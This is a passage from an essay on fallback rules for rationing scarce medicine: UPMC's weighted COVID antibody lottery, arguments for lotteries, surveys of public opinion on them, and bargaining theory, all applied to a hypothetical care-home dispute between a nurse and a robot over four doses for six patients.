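A lottery gives each patient a chance that nobody can improve by arriving early or arguing well. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a system of 35 hospitals, ran. In December 2021, Pennsylvania told UPMC to expect 450 doses of a drug that helped protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. More than 200,000 people were potentially eligible.

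A committee of clinicians, community representatives and outreach experts designed the lottery in two weeks. It rejected first come, first served and letting doctors put patients forward, because it thought neither method would give everybody a meaningful chance and both would probably widen existing health inequalities.

The committee limited the first draw to the 10,834 people with the weakest immune systems. Staff found them by searching medical records, so nobody had to apply. Each person got one entry, and the 1,800 who lived in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods got a second. People in these neighbourhoods were more likely to catch the virus, and many belonged to groups with high death rates. The state's guidelines did not allow UPMC to consider race directly.

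A team that could not see anyone's identity or background picked the winners with an online random number generator, and two of its members checked that the team followed the procedure. Staff then telephoned the winners, who could take up to a week to consult their own doctors.

People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 131 of the 450 doses (29%), compared with an average of 17% in simulated draws without the extra entries. About 7.3% of people from these neighbourhoods won, compared with 3.5% of everyone else. Black patients won 9.1% of the doses, up from 7.1% in the simulations.

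Only 125 of the 450 lottery winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 could not be reached by telephone, 46 turned out to be ineligible, and 12 dropped out during scheduling. Only 3 of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. Staff reached a smaller share of the Black winners, and fewer of those they reached agreed to have the drug. The extra entries made the draw more equal but did not remove the barriers after it. UPMC repeated the lottery about every two weeks, as new supplies arrived, and eventually offered the drug to everybody in the group.

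The care home could learn from this by drawing all six names in order instead of stopping at four. If a winner refused the drug or turned out to be allergic, the patient drawn fifth would get the dose without another dispute.

Extra entries would have a weaker effect in the home. At UPMC, a second entry roughly doubled a person's chance because there were few doses for many people. With four doses for six patients, giving two entries to each of the two sickest would raise their chances only from 67% to 83% and lower each of the other four patients' chances to 59%.

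### When reasons run out

UPMC selected people by medical need first and used chance only within the neediest group. Bond and colleagues defend this order. They argue that fairness requires a lottery, or something very like one, when there is not enough of something for everyone, the relevant reasons do not settle who should get it, and the choice must be impartial.

Reasons can fail to settle a choice because two claims are equally strong or because nobody has enough information to compare them. Two claims may also be "on a par", meaning that each is stronger in some ways and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. In an example from Bond and colleagues, 20 patients qualify for a drug but there is money to treat only 15. The ten with clearly stronger claims get the drug, and a lottery among the other ten decides who gets the remaining five places.

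This argument cannot resolve the dispute between the nurse and the robot, because they disagree about whether any reasons remain for choosing one patient over another. The nurse thinks the severity of each patient's illness settles the matter. If the home draws lots among all six patients after a deadlock, it adopts the robot's plan. The argument supports MIXED if the two sickest patients stand out and the other four are hard to tell apart, but it supports URGENCY if the fourth patient is much sicker than the fifth.

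The home could instead hold a lottery in which the nurse and the robot each write down their favourite plan and a coin toss chooses between them. Neither would gain by naming a different plan, so this rule avoids the insincere voting described earlier. But it gives the robot as much power as the nurse, and it could select a terrible plan if either of them proposed one. The home should therefore allow only plans that the doctor has already approved.

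Bond and colleagues think that people who lose a lottery should be able to enter the next one. A loser could in principle also appeal by arguing that the rules of the draw were broken or that the loser's claim was clearly stronger than the winner's, but Bond and colleagues know of no health system that lets patients formally contest individual decisions of this kind.

### What the public thinks of lotteries

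Many ethicists support lotteries for scarce medicine, but the public is less enthusiastic. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021. Participants read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the clinic would draw names, and the others that an independent committee of doctors would choose the nurses it believed would benefit most.

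Participants rated how much they agreed that the method was appropriate, from 0 to 100. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee averaged 61.

| Country | Lottery | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 21 | 51 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| India | 62 | 70 |

The committee scored higher in all 14 countries, although the gaps in China, India and Uganda were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons.

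The story may have biased participants towards the committee by implying that it could tell which nurses would benefit most. Participants also did not consider a case where the decision-makers had already failed to agree, so some might accept a lottery as a last resort even if they disliked it as a first choice.

But an earlier study of Dutch students, which Thomas and colleagues describe, suggests that many people want somebody to choose between patients rather than toss a coin, even when they see no good reason to prefer either one. The students imagined a hospital with one free bed and two patients who would both die without treatment. Most said that the patients were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin, and the rest picked one of the patients.

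Even when people oppose a lottery, the alternatives may cause as much resentment or more. Thomas and colleagues cite research by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues on people who learned that they had missed out on a vaccine at first. These people were more likely to refuse the vaccine later if the clinic had used a lottery than if they did not know the method. They were more likely still to refuse it if the clinic had prioritized certain groups, such as people in areas with more infections.

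### How a fallback changes the talks before it

A party that expects to win under the fallback has no reason to concede, as the bargaining example showed. With a supervisor, the effect depends on what each side expects the supervisor to choose. In that example, the nurse scored URGENCY at 9, MIXED at 7 and LOTTERY at 3, and the robot scored them at 2, 6 and 8. Suppose both expect the doctor to choose either URGENCY or LOTTERY, and q is the probability of URGENCY. Waiting for the doctor is then worth, on average:

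nurse: 9q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 6q

robot: 2q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 6q

The nurse does better by accepting MIXED if q is below 2/3, and the robot does if q is above 1/3. If both think the doctor is equally likely to choose either plan, they have good reason to settle on MIXED. If both know that the doctor nearly always puts need first, the nurse will wait for the doctor to decide.

Talks can also fail because both sides are too optimistic. If the nurse thinks q is 0.8 and the robot's program estimates it at 0.2, waiting seems worth 7.8 to the nurse and 6.8 to the robot, so both reject MIXED. Pairs of business students who negotiated over sacred land likewise failed most often when they focused on their principles and expected to win in court. The home could correct such errors by publishing the doctor's past decisions. But if these showed that the doctor always took the same side, that side would stop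 conceding.

Labour negotiators have a similar problem with arbitrators, outsiders who settle a dispute when talks fail. If an arbitrator usually splits the difference, each side gains by making an extreme demand. In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer unchanged, and Major League Baseball later adopted this rule for salary disputes. Under this rule, the doctor in the care home would have to choose either the nurse's last proposal or the robot's. If the doctor seemed likely to prefer a compromise, a nurse who moved to MIXED would have a good chance of beating a robot that stayed at LOTTERY. The robot would have a similar reason to move.

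RobEthiChor's robots do not consider the first-come, first-served fallback when they negotiate. A robot that arrived first will still give way if its user's grades favour the other person, even though its user would go first if the talks failed. The fallback therefore gives people who arrive early another reason to adopt a selfish profile.

### Choosing a fallback for the care home

| Rule | Speed | Fairness | How somebody could manipulate it | Who must be present |
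|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Minutes, if somebody answers | Depends on the supervisor's judgment | By giving the supervisor a one-sided account | A qualified person, at least by phone |
| Vote | Slower, because the voters must gather | Can leave a minority with nothing | By changing the order of votes, voting insincerely or adding robots | All the voters |
| Queue | Immediate, if the order is clear | Favours people who can arrive early | By asking early or jumping the queue | Somebody to record the order |
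| Lottery between patients | Minutes | Gives equal chances but ignores need unless weighted | By rigging the draw or the list of names | Somebody to draw and a witness |
| Coin toss between plans | Minutes | Treats the negotiators equally, but not necessarily the patients | By proposing an extreme plan | Both negotiators |

In the medicine example, asking a supervisor is the best first step, because only a supervisor can look for more doses or prescribe a substitute. The home also needs a rule for when no supervisor answers. A vote would not help, because the nurse and the robot would tie. The order of a queue would depend on where residents sleep or who can reach a call bell. That leaves a lottery, or a plan the doctor has approved in advance.

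MIXED would be a reasonable plan to approve in advance, because it is neither negotiator's favourite. But it is the worst of the three plans for the third and fourth sickest patients, so if missing a dose would put either of them in serious danger, the doctor should choose URGENCY instead.

If the doses must leave by 9.40, as in the earlier example, the nurse and the robot could talk until 9.20, then spend ten minutes trying to reach the doctor and ten trying to reach the pharmacist. If nobody has answered by 9.40, the nurse sends out doses for the two sickest patients and draws lots to rank the other four, with a colleague watching. The first two get the remaining doses, and the other two go to the top of the list for the next delivery. If the robot's rules forbid it to take part, it records its objection and the nurse delivers the doses.
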